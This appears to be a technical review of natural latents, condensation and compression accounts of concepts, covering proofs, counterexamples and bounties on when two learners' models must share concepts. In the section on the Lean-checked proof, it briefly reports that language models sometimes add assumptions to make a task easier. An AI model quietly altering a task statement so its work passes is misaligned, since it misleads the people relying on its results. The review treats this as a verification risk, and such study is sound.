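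The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's latents may contain far more than Alice's, and hers need not determine his unless his are natural too. This is the useful direction if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system with a more detailed model, because her concept would have a counterpart in its model even though she lacks much of what that model contains.

The "only if" half follows from Bob's freedom to choose any latent that mediates between X1 and X2. X1 always does, since nothing about X1 remains uncertain once its value is known. Bob may therefore take X1 as his latent, and Alice's guarantee then requires X1 to determine Λ_A. He may also take X2, so X2 must determine Λ_A too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it must be natural.

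In the earlier example of the two coins, Bob in effect used an observable as a latent, since he had no hidden variable and predicted the second toss directly from the first. But if X1 is a detailed photograph, a learner with limited memory is unlikely to store all of it to predict X2.

The necessity result therefore shows that Alice needs a natural latent if she wants protection against every possible Bob, but it leaves open whether real learners can share other latents. If Alice knew that Bob's latent could take only a few values, he usually couldn't choose X1 as his latent, and the proof would fail. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by claiming that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints". Restrictions on real learners might guarantee the translation of many other concepts, but this theorem cannot show which ones.

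### Gases, slow variables and dice

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example from physics is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Each chunk of the gas contains so many molecules that measuring any chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate. Chaotic motion destroys other connections between chunks that are not too close together, so their detailed states are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent over the chunks. They offer this as an intuitive argument and don't calculate the errors.

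The same reasoning applies to a system at two different times, if some part of its state changes slowly and the rest is quickly scrambled. We can calculate the errors for the four-state chain in the discussion of the telephone theorem. Let X1 be the starting state, X2 the state ten steps later, and Λ the block in which the chain started. Λ mediates exactly between X1 and X2, because the first step erases the chain's position within the block. X1 determines Λ, and X2 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The block is therefore a good natural latent at ten steps, even though it has no special role in the telephone theorem.

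At 1,000 steps, X2 leaves 0.99 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the block. The observables are almost independent, so an empty latent, which contains no information, is nearly natural. At 100 steps, neither latent works well, because X2 leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the block and the empty latent leaves 0.56 bits of dependence unexplained. The framework can therefore describe how a concept stops being useful with distance, but there may be a wide range of distances at which neither latent fits.

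How the observables are grouped matters. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it as all 1,000. That satisfies the weaker redundancy condition from March, but the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. The September condition is harder to meet because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as X1 and the second 500 as X2. Each half alone gives a good estimate, and there are only two redundancy errors to add.

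The grouping reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the example of the coin with unknown bias, no finite number of tosses determines the bias exactly, so a latent that each half determines has to be a rounded version of it. If the latent records only which tenth of the range contains the bias, roughly 0.4 bits of uncertainty about it remain after 500 tosses, mostly from cases in which the bias is near a boundary between tenths. Rounding also weakens mediation, because both halves still carry information about where the bias lies within its tenth. This leaves roughly half a bit of dependence between the halves unexplained. More tosses would reduce the uncertainty about the latent but increase the unexplained dependence. The hidden choice between two coins avoids this problem because there are only two possibilities, but temperature has the same problem as the bias because it can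 vary continuously.

The exact average of the observed rolls would be a worse latent than the underlying bias. The 2023 post explains that anyone who knew the exact frequencies over all 1,000 rolls and the results of 999 of them could work out the last result. The rolls would therefore not be independent given the latent, and 999 of them would not be enough to determine the latent. Both conditions would fail because of the average's last few digits, which are the only ones that differ from the bias.

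### How much the assumptions demand

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, and it can fail when they agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample involving a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice believes that the output copies the input, while Bob believes that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other possibility a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

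The million-bit input is a natural latent for Alice, and the empty latent is natural for Bob, both with errors below a billionth of a bit. Yet the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, while their latents differ by a million bits. With larger channels and smaller probabilities, the difference between the latents can grow exponentially relative to the divergence. A small KL divergence between predictions therefore does not, in general, guarantee similar natural latents.

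The counterexample is sound, but a 50-bit disagreement is small only relative to the size of the channel. It corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, and a single transmission would almost certainly show which agent was right. Alice and Bob could not both have kept their opinions after watching the channel in use. One commenter also questioned whether the behaviour is a defect. A short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain contains little information compared with the brain, but it can reasonably change which concepts a neuroscientist uses.

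The post suggests several repairs. The most developed one builds each agent's latent by redrawing every observable from its distribution given the others. If the agents' predictions are close, the resulting latents are close too, but the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. The post calls this bound "mediocre", and it is most useful when there are few observables.

Agreement on how to divide the world into observables is at least as demanding. In the earlier example of two particles on a line, the side they are on is a natural latent over their positions. If the observables are instead their centre of mass and separation, the empty latent is natural, provided the noise is normally distributed. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on every prediction about the particles and still have different natural latents. A reviewer of the 2023 post noted that Wentworth's writing does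 not make clear how to separate these variables out of a general stream of data, but thought this acceptable for the time being.

Bob's latents must also explain all the dependence between X1 and X2. This is easier to satisfy because Λ_B can include every latent in his model, and any shortfall is added to the error bound. If his model leaves 0.1 bits of dependence unexplained, the bound rises by 0.1 bits. But if it leaves as much unexplained as Alice's latent contains, the guarantee is useless. With two batches of ten tosses, a model in which the batches are independent would miss almost the full bit needed to identify the coin.

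On Alice's side, redundancy excludes concepts that depend on a whole pattern. For example, whether a word is a palindrome depends on how its two halves match, so it can't be determined from either half alone. A person might care a great deal about such a property, but it would not be a redund over the halves. It might be one over different observables, such as two complete copies of the word.

### From a guaranteed translation to a usable one

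Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latents to Alice's exists. It does not provide the function or limit how hard it is to compute. If Bob used a scrambled copy of X1 as his latent, the translation would be hard to compute for the same reason that a one-way permutation is hard to invert. A researcher studying a neural network would face a milder version of this difficulty, because the relevant information might be spread across many internal variables.

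Wentworth and Lorell argue that two speakers who use words for natural latents can be sure that a translation exists in principle, but they still have to work out which latent each word refers to and which parts of the world that latent is defined over.

They also suggest that scientists might use this guarantee to check which of their concepts are likely to carry over to future theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts should carry over to any new theory that explains the interactions between them. General relativity, for example, has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. However, scientists often adopt a new theory because its predictions differ from the old one's, so here too it matters how well the guarantee holds when predictions agree only approximately.

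The theorem also does not show that any learner will use a natural latent as a distinct part of its model. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that learners will. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, since anything larger wastes capacity. A system that must keep working when individual inputs are missing or wrong should track information it can recover from many inputs, and the natural latent is the largest body of such information. Both arguments are plausible, but testing them requires experiments on real learners.

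The argument from limited capacity also weakens as capacity grows. The reviewer of the 2023 post suggested that a learner with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The catalogue would still determine whether something was a tree, so the theorem would hold. But a person looking inside the learner for a single variable that meant "tree" might not find one.

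## Proofs and failed proofs about when natural latents exist

The translation theorem is only useful if Alice has a natural latent, and most probability distributions have no exact one. We can see which do by drawing a grid with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, and marking every combination that can occur. An exact natural latent exists only if the rows and columns can be sorted into separate blocks, with every marked cell inside a block and X1 and X2 independent within each block. X1 and X2 then always indicate the same block, and the latent is that block's label. The four-state chain that never switches blocks has this structure.

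The 2025 post *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* explains why the only possible exact natural latent is this label, with or without irrelevant noise added. If two values can occur together, an exact redund must be the same whether it is computed from the first or the second. It must also be the same for any other value that can occur with either of them, and so on along the chain. It can therefore change only between blocks, so every exact redund is a function of the block label.

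A little noise merges all the blocks into one. If the second of two fair bits copies the first with one error in a billion, all four combinations can occur, so the only exact redund is a constant. But the bits are not independent, so a constant doesn't mediate between them, and no exact natural latent exists. The same is true of two batches of ten tosses from the hidden coin, because either possible coin could produce any sequence. The theory therefore has to work with approximate natural latents.

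### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Approximate natural latents can be deterministic or stochastic. In a *deterministic* natural latent, the kind used in the translation theorem, each observable nearly determines the latent's value. In a *stochastic* one, each observable only has to carry nearly all the information about the latent that the two observables carry together. The mediation error, I(X1; X2 | Λ), is the same for both. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) in the deterministic case, and I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2) in the stochastic case. Any deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

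The coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 500, shows the difference. The full bias fails as a deterministic latent because neither batch reveals all its digits. The stochastic condition measures only how much the second batch would add to an estimate from the first, which is about half a bit. The bias mediates exactly, so its three errors total about 1 bit. Keeping only the first decimal digit removes the digits that can't be recovered and gives a deterministic latent whose three errors total about 1.5 bits, a modest increase.

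Stochastic latents are also easier to compute. Wentworth and Lorell's method redraws X1 from its distribution given X2, redraws X2 from its distribution given X1, and uses the new pair as the latent. If the grid has exact blocks, both new values fall in the original block but are otherwise random, so the pair amounts to the block label plus noise. For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell argued that the new pair comes close to the best natural latent available.

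In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one that is nearly as good. If the stochastic latent had errors of at most ε, they hoped to find a deterministic one with errors of at most 2ε or 3ε. Deterministic latents gave cleaner theorems, but they warned in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* that restricting the theory to deterministic latents without such a result would probably mean "assuming our way out of reality".

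### The failed proof of August 2025

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where the symbol ∃ means "there exists". It had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a new one drawn from its distribution given X2 alone. X1 then adds nothing to what X2 reveals about the new latent, so one redundancy condition holds exactly.
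2. Improve the new latent until none of its three errors can fall without another rising. At that point, any two latent values that can occur with the same value of X2 turn out to imply the same probabilities for X1.
3. Merge such values, which makes no error worse. Each value of X2 is now compatible with only one value of the latent, so X2 determines it.

A commenter illustrated the result with the temperature of a room, which affects whether a mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature. Merging the temperatures that have the same effect on the mirror leaves a cruder latent, which is whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. Another commenter added that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as fog.

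The mistake was in the first step, which relied on an earlier result. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that after the latent is redrawn, the other redundancy error is at most nine times the original ε. The proof treated the square root of an error as a distance and split the distance it needed to bound into three parts, each at most √ε. The total distance was then at most 3√ε, which would make the error at most 9ε.

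Treating errors this way is accurate only when the probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell tried to guarantee this by hiding the latent's value on all but a tiny fraction of occasions, which shrinks every error in proportion. But it also shrinks both probabilities in a comparison by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For example, probabilities of four in a thousand and one in a thousand become four in a million and one in a million, which still have a ratio of four.

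Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw after spending about 20 hours working through the proof to gain experience with the subject. Their first counterexample had a ratio above ten. Stronger versions, some with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, showed that the ratio has no upper limit, so a larger constant could not have fixed the step. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and attributed them to numerical error. Harwood and Gillen suspected the same until they repeated the calculation with higher-precision arithmetic.

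Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They salvaged a smaller result. If the latent is redrawn from one observable and then from the other, the KL divergence between the original distribution and the final one is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This didn't repair the proof, because it doesn't bound the redundancy errors of the redrawn latent.

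The translation theorems of September 2025 still hold, because they assume a deterministic natural latent from the start and don't rely on converting a stochastic one. But Wentworth and Lorell had written the paper believing they could make this assumption without loss of generality, and they had to withdraw that claim.

### Copying an observable or using a constant

The conjecture was still open after the proof failed, and Harwood and Gillen then looked for either a new proof or a counterexample. Harwood began with two deterministic latents that exist for any pair of observables.

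The first is a copy of X1, which always mediates exactly. Its only error is the uncertainty that X2 leaves about X1, which is H(X1|X2). A copy of X2 has an error of H(X2|X1) in the same way. The second is a constant, the empty latent of earlier examples, whose only error is the dependence it leaves unexplained, I(X1; X2). Choosing the best of the three gives a deterministic latent with a total error of at most

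min[I(X1; X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of X1, flipped with probability a. A copy of one bit works well as the latent when flips are rare, and a constant works well when flips are so common that the bits are nearly independent. The table gives the errors in bits.

| Probability of a flip | Copy | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
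| 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The two errors cross at a flip probability of about 11%. In numerical searches, the best deterministic latent was a copy below this point and a constant above it.

A stochastic latent can do better near the crossing. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe the best one they found. When the bits disagree, the latent is a fair coin toss. When they agree, it usually takes their shared value (about 95% of the time at the crossing). Its three errors add up to about 0.275 bits there, compared with 0.5 for the best deterministic latent. This ratio of 1.82 was the worst they found for any pair of two-valued observables. If the probability of a flip is above 25%, the constant appears to be the best latent of either kind, and the ratio is 1.

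They also ran a long search over pairs of three-valued observables, where the largest credible ratios clustered around 1.79. They considered all this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. However, their optimiser often got stuck on latents that were only locally optimal, and the problem grew quickly with the number of values.

A general proof of the conjecture cannot use only copies and constants as latents. A commenter gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits each, whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but a copy of either string has an error of k bits, and so does a constant.

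### The computer-checked proof of August 2026

Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models. The models wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step. The theorem concerns any two observables with finitely many values. It states that there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

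I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2)].

Lorell's proof gives a constant C of 1,771 for all distributions. The proof settles the conjecture in principle, but C is far above the hoped-for 2 or 3. For the fair bit and its noisy copy, using a copy or a constant as the latent already guarantees an error of at most 0.5 bits. The theorem improves on this only if a stochastic latent has a total error below 0.0003 bits. Other contributors have since reported cutting C to 698 and then to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.005 bits. One contributor also reports a proof that C must be at least 1.948. That is above the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found, so their searches missed some harder cases.

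Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one its author intended. A mismatch is a real risk with language models, which sometimes add assumptions to make a task easier. In this case, another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand before the announcement, and Lorell's proof, with a little connecting code, also proved that version. The proof also passed a stricter checking program. Nobody has reported a flaw, but Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, and the proof gives no practical method for finding Γ.

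The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A stronger version that didn't allow the mediation error to rise would be false. In the example of the fair bit with an 11% chance of a flip, suppose a stochastic latent reveals X1 on a random 1% of occasions and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is slightly too high. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.5 bits, 100 times those of the stochastic latent. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X1 less often. In this example, allowing the mediation error to rise by 0.005 bits solves the problem, because the constant then qualifies.

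Combined with the translation theorem, the new result means that if Alice's model has a good enough stochastic latent, then there is also a deterministic one that Bob's latents must determine. This deterministic latent may be a coarser version of hers, such as the first digit of a bias.

### Whether a largest redund always exists

Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty in May 2025 for a result that would also have settled the first conjecture. The question was whether any two observables have a *maximal redund*, an approximate redund that captures nearly everything about the observables that any other approximate redund captures. If the other redunds had errors of at most ε, its errors could be at most a small multiple of ε. Unlike a natural latent, a maximal redund would not have to explain all the dependence between the observables. With no errors allowed, the block label is a maximal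 redund, and a commenter noted that it is closely related to Gács–Körner common information, an older measure from information theory.

The approximate version fails because many small errors can add up. The same commenter sketched a counterexample using many independent pairs of fair bits. X1 contains the first bit of each pair, and X2 contains a noisy copy of each. With a flip probability of 0.1%, any one bit of X1 is a redund with an error of about 0.011 bits. A maximal redund for 1,000 pairs would have to capture nearly all of these bits, and a copy of X1 would have an error of about 11 bits, 1,000 times as much. The commenter had not ruled out a better latent that avoids this growth. But any latent that captures most of a noisy pair's shared bit must have some error, because the only exact redund for such a pair is a constant. The pairs are independent, so these errors add up, and no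 fixed multiple of ε can bound the total for every number of pairs.

A later counterexample uses a single string of n random bits. X1 is the string, and X2 is a perfect copy except that, with probability ε, the whole copy is erased. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, while the entire string has an error of nε. A latent that goes blank whenever the copy is erased also has an error larger than ε, because it depends on whether an erasure happened, which cannot be determined from X1. Its error is about 21ε when ε is one in a million, and the multiple grows without limit as ε shrinks.

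The conjecture as posted is therefore false, though a weaker version might hold. In the noisy-pairs example, an error of 11 bits is only about 1% of the information that X1 and X2 share. The commenter who proposed that example suggested allowing a redund a larger error when it captures more shared information. The measure would then be the fraction of the redund's content that is redundant.

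## Compression accounts of concepts

The natural latents approach defines a concept as information that several observables share. An older approach starts with one body of data and looks for its shortest description. On this view, a good concept is the part of the description that states a regularity, leaving only the accidental details to be listed. The two approaches overlap because a regularity is shared by many parts of the data.

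### Two-part codes

A *two-part code* first states a model and then gives the details that the model leaves open. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Writing out every result takes 1,000 bits. A shorter method is to state the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because it has 1,001 possible values, and then say which of the sequences with 900 heads occurred. There are about 2^464 of these, so the second part takes about 464 bits and the total is about 474.

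The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, favours the model with the smallest total description length. The table shows this total in bits for four models of a sequence with 450 heads in each half. It excludes the few bits needed to specify which kind of model is in use.

| What the first part states | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
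| Number of heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Number of heads in each half | 18 | 461 | 479 |
| The whole sequence | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Counting the halves separately adds 8 bits to the first part and saves fewer than 4 in the second, so the principle favours a single coin with a single bias. If the halves had contained 480 and 420 heads, separate counts would have taken 448 bits in total, against 474 for a single count, and the principle would have favoured a change of bias halfway through.

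A measure of compression has to include the length of the model, because otherwise a model that memorised the data would always score best. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text from Wikipedia, therefore adds the length of the decompression program to the length of the compressed file.

### Algorithmic sufficient statistics

Algorithmic information theory extends the comparison from four models to every model that a computer program can describe. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The model is now a set S of strings that includes x. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. S is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic* for x if this two-part description is about as short as any description of x can be:

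K(S) + log₂|S| ≈ K(x).

In that case x is a typical member of S, meaning it has no further regularity that would let a shorter program pick it out of S. The set containing only x always qualifies, just as a copy of an observable always mediates. The *minimal* sufficient statistic is the qualifying set with the shortest description, which captures the regularities in x and omits its accidental details.

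The set of all sequences with 900 heads qualifies for most of its members, but not for the one that repeats nine heads and a tail 100 times. A very short program prints that sequence, while picking it out of the set takes 464 bits.

These lengths depend on the programming language, or *reference machine*. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter added in front, so the two languages' values of K differ by at most a constant, however long the string. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, points out that this constant matters less to the compression ratio as the data grow. But the choice between concepts depends on differences in length, which can be small. In the table, the description using separate counts is only 5 bits longer, and an interpreter is usually much longer than 5 bits. Two learners with different internal languages could therefore settle on different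 concepts from the same limited data, even if both compressed it as well as possible.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate K(x) for every x, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would have to be below a million bits too, which is a contradiction. A learner can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest. Statisticians who use minimum description length avoid the problem by comparing a limited class of models, as in the table.

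### Summaries for predicting something else

The descriptions so far preserve every detail of the data, but a learner usually needs less. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives MP3 files as an example of keeping only the information that serves a goal, since they leave out frequencies that people can't hear.

In the *information bottleneck* method, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, the goal is to predict a second variable, Y. The learner computes a summary T from X, possibly with some randomness, and chooses it to minimise

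I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y).

The first term is the information T keeps about X, the second is the information T has about Y, and β sets how many bits of the first are worth keeping to gain one bit of the second. When β is very large, the best T groups together the values of X that give the same probabilities for Y. In the four-state chain, if X is the starting state and Y is the state ten steps later, T is the block. This reduces X from 2 bits to 1 and keeps all 0.92 bits of its information about Y.

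This T is the minimal mediator between X and Y on X's side, because any other mediator that can be computed from X determines it. But T may not be a natural latent, because the method doesn't require that T can be recovered from Y. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that is flipped 11% of the time. As β grows, T becomes a copy of X, and knowing Y still leaves half a bit of uncertainty about T. When β is below about 1.64, the best T is a constant, because each bit kept about X gives at most 0.61 bits about Y.

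Someone also has to choose Y. Researchers who study colour words have used the method with particular choices of X and Y. Möller and Polani applied a variant of the bottleneck to agreement between learners in *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*. They gave simulated agents separate representations of a simple environment and used the method to extract one the group could share. The shared representation appeared to capture more of the environment's regularity than the individual ones did. Because the method imposed the agreement, this doesn't show that the agents would have reached it by themselves.

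Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, applies a similar idea to processes in time. X is a process's whole past and Y is its whole future. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal state can be computed from any other summary of the past that predicts the future equally well, so it is the minimal mediator that can be computed from the past.

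Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it prints either symbol with equal probability, and after a 1 it always prints 0. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Inferring the past from the future requires only the first symbol of the future, which also mediates between past and future and has the same entropy. Each symbol leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the other, so neither determines the other, and the process has no exact natural latent between past and future. The causal state is the best summary for predicting forwards, but a learner with a different purpose could reasonably use something else.

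### Condensation

The bottleneck and causal states each produce one summary. Neither specifies how to divide information into separate concepts, which is also the main weakness of natural latents. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) tries to specify this by changing what makes a description good. An ordinary compressed file is short, but a reader normally has to decompress all of it to learn anything. A birdwatcher looking up one visit in her compressed diary would be better off with a slightly longer version that she could consult in parts.

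Demski explains the theory with an imaginary information desk, where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, the clerk would fetch that explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. Moving it to a third notebook with both sets of tags means the clerk fetches it only once.

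In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X1, …, Xn and the notebooks are latents. There is one latent, Λ_A, for each non-empty set A of observables, though most of them can be empty. Λ_A *contributes to* the observables in A, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it. The latents *above* Λ_A are those whose sets include all of A and at least one more observable. For any set Q of observables, the score is

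score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A),

where the sum covers every A that shares at least one member with Q. The latents in the sum determine the observables in Q, so the score can never be lower than the joint entropy of those observables, H(Q). A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals H(Q) for every Q.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then equally likely to be either of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The table gives the scores, in bits, for three ways of organising this information. The first stores each word separately. The second stores the topic once for all three words, plus one bit for each word. The third stores the topic for words 2 and 3 only, so it has to store word 1 in full.

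| Words in Q | H(Q) | Separate words | Topic for all three | Topic for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second is perfect. Only the last row matters for ordinary compression, but condensation has to do well on every row, so each piece of shared information must be attached to exactly the observables that share it.

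Given that the latents determine the observables, a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two further conditions. First, every observable in A must determine Λ_A by itself, as any one of the words reveals the topic. Second, the latents must form a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents above it. The first condition is the redundancy condition, and it is just as demanding here. Any uncertainty an observable leaves about such a latent adds to the score for that observable, so the hidden coin again works far better as a latent over batches of ten tosses than over single tosses.

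Clusters of points show how the theory handles hierarchy. Suppose the data are 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with nearby centres within each group, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set but very badly on the last point alone, because every earlier variable contributes to that point. A model that generates all the points from a single list of random numbers has the same problem with small sets.

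A much better condensation stores the shape once for all 36 points, a group centre for each pair of clusters, a centre for each cluster, and the remaining noise separately for each point. A person would probably use these concepts. The scores are still not perfect, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

Some distributions have no good condensation. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and X3 records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so two observables can't both determine a latent unless it is constant. A perfect condensation would therefore have to store each variable separately, which takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

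Demski also considers the rules about notebooks artificial. If visitors asked one question at a time and storage space were unlimited, the most efficient arrangement would be to store a separate compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts. The theory also ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. An algorithmic version replaces entropies with the lengths of actual strings. But as Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance*, recording one toss then takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so storing the bias saves no space unless each observable combines several tosses. He suggests allowing symbols of fractional length, but has not worked out the details.

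### What two condensations must share

Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same observables, a latent in one together with all the latents above it determines the corresponding set of latents in the other, and vice versa.

The individual latents don't have to match. In the example of the three words, Alice's latent for the first word might record only its position, first or second, on the list for its topic, while Bob's is the word itself. Both take one bit once the topic is known, so both condensations are perfect. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but recovering Bob's from Alice's also requires the topic.

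Condensation only partly separates blended concepts, as the gear shows. Suppose every patch of the gear and its housing reveals their common temperature, and every patch of the gear also reveals its speed. Temperature then contributes to all the patches and has nothing above it, so any two perfect condensations must agree on it exactly. But a learner could still replace speed with a blend of speed and temperature, because the blend determines the speed once the temperature is known. Condensation distinguishes concepts only by which observables they bear on, so if speed and temperature contributed to exactly the same patches, it would put them in a single latent.

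When the scores are imperfect, information can leak between neighbouring latents. A more general theorem bounds how well a somewhat larger bundle in one model determines a latent in the other. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes an approximate uniqueness theorem, under which the latents of two models that meet certain information-theoretic conditions approximately correspond.

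*Almost perfect condensation* is a set of conditions that relaxes the requirement that a single observable reveal each latent. The conditions limit the number of latents, require groups of latents to be nearly independent given the latents they share, and require each latent to be recoverable from any set that includes more than a fixed number of the observables it contributes to. The hidden coin easily meets the last requirement, since any ten tosses nearly reveal it. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that low scores imply the independence and recovery conditions. The reverse implication requires a stronger recovery condition, because small sets that reveal little about a latent also raise the score.

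If the latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables, two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, each latent in one should still be nearly determined by a small group of latents in the other. For example, one person might record a random walk's position at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on, while another starts from slightly different cut points. Their latents won't match one to one, but a few of one person's recorded positions give a good estimate of each of the other's.

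There is still no evidence that real learners form matching condensations. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, but did not test whether two representations with good scores agree. On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. The observables were fixed positions in the passage, and a topic or phrase can occur anywhere, so this result doesn't mean that web text lacks shared concepts.

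### Condensations and natural latents

In March 2026, researchers proved that condensations and natural latents can be converted into one another under certain conditions. A simple construction turns a natural latent into a condensation: the natural latent contributes to all the observables, each observable is also stored separately, and every other latent is left empty. Mediation ensures that the observables share almost nothing beyond the natural latent, and redundancy ensures that the answer to any question about them nearly reveals it. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, no score exceeds its entropy by more than 2ε.

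In the other direction, for any set of observables in an approximate condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two of them together form a natural latent in the weaker sense of March 2025. This combined latent approximately mediates between the observables and can be recovered after dropping any one of them. For the 36 points, it includes the shape and all the group and cluster centres. Any 35 points give a good estimate of it, but one point gives almost no information about the centre of a cluster in the other group.

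The stronger kind of natural latent, which each observable determines on its own, requires nearly all the information that the chosen observables share to be in latents that contribute to every one of them. The points in a single cluster meet this condition because they share the same shape and centres, but the full set of 36 points doesn't because each cluster has its own centre. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each over a different set of observables.

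The uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. A latent that contributes to every observable has no other latents above it, so two perfect condensations must agree on it even when no other latents are included. Condensation extends this result to a whole system of concepts, including ones that apply to only part of the data. For those concepts, the theorem guarantees agreement only when the concepts above them are included.

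Eisenstat's theorem for perfect condensations also requires more of Bob than Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem does, because both models must be well organised. In the translation theorem, Alice could check her own latent, and Bob's only had to mediate. If Bob stored the 36 points as one block of numbers, he might predict them perfectly, but Eisenstat's theorem would not apply.

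## Statistical results on when hidden variables can be recovered

The translation theorem identifies latents that Alice can rely on regardless of which latents Bob uses. Statisticians have long studied the different problem of when data, combined with assumptions about how the data arose, determine the latents behind them.

A model is *identifiable* if different parameter settings always give different distributions of observables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example of a non-identifiable model. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses could distinguish a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and standard deviation of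 4.

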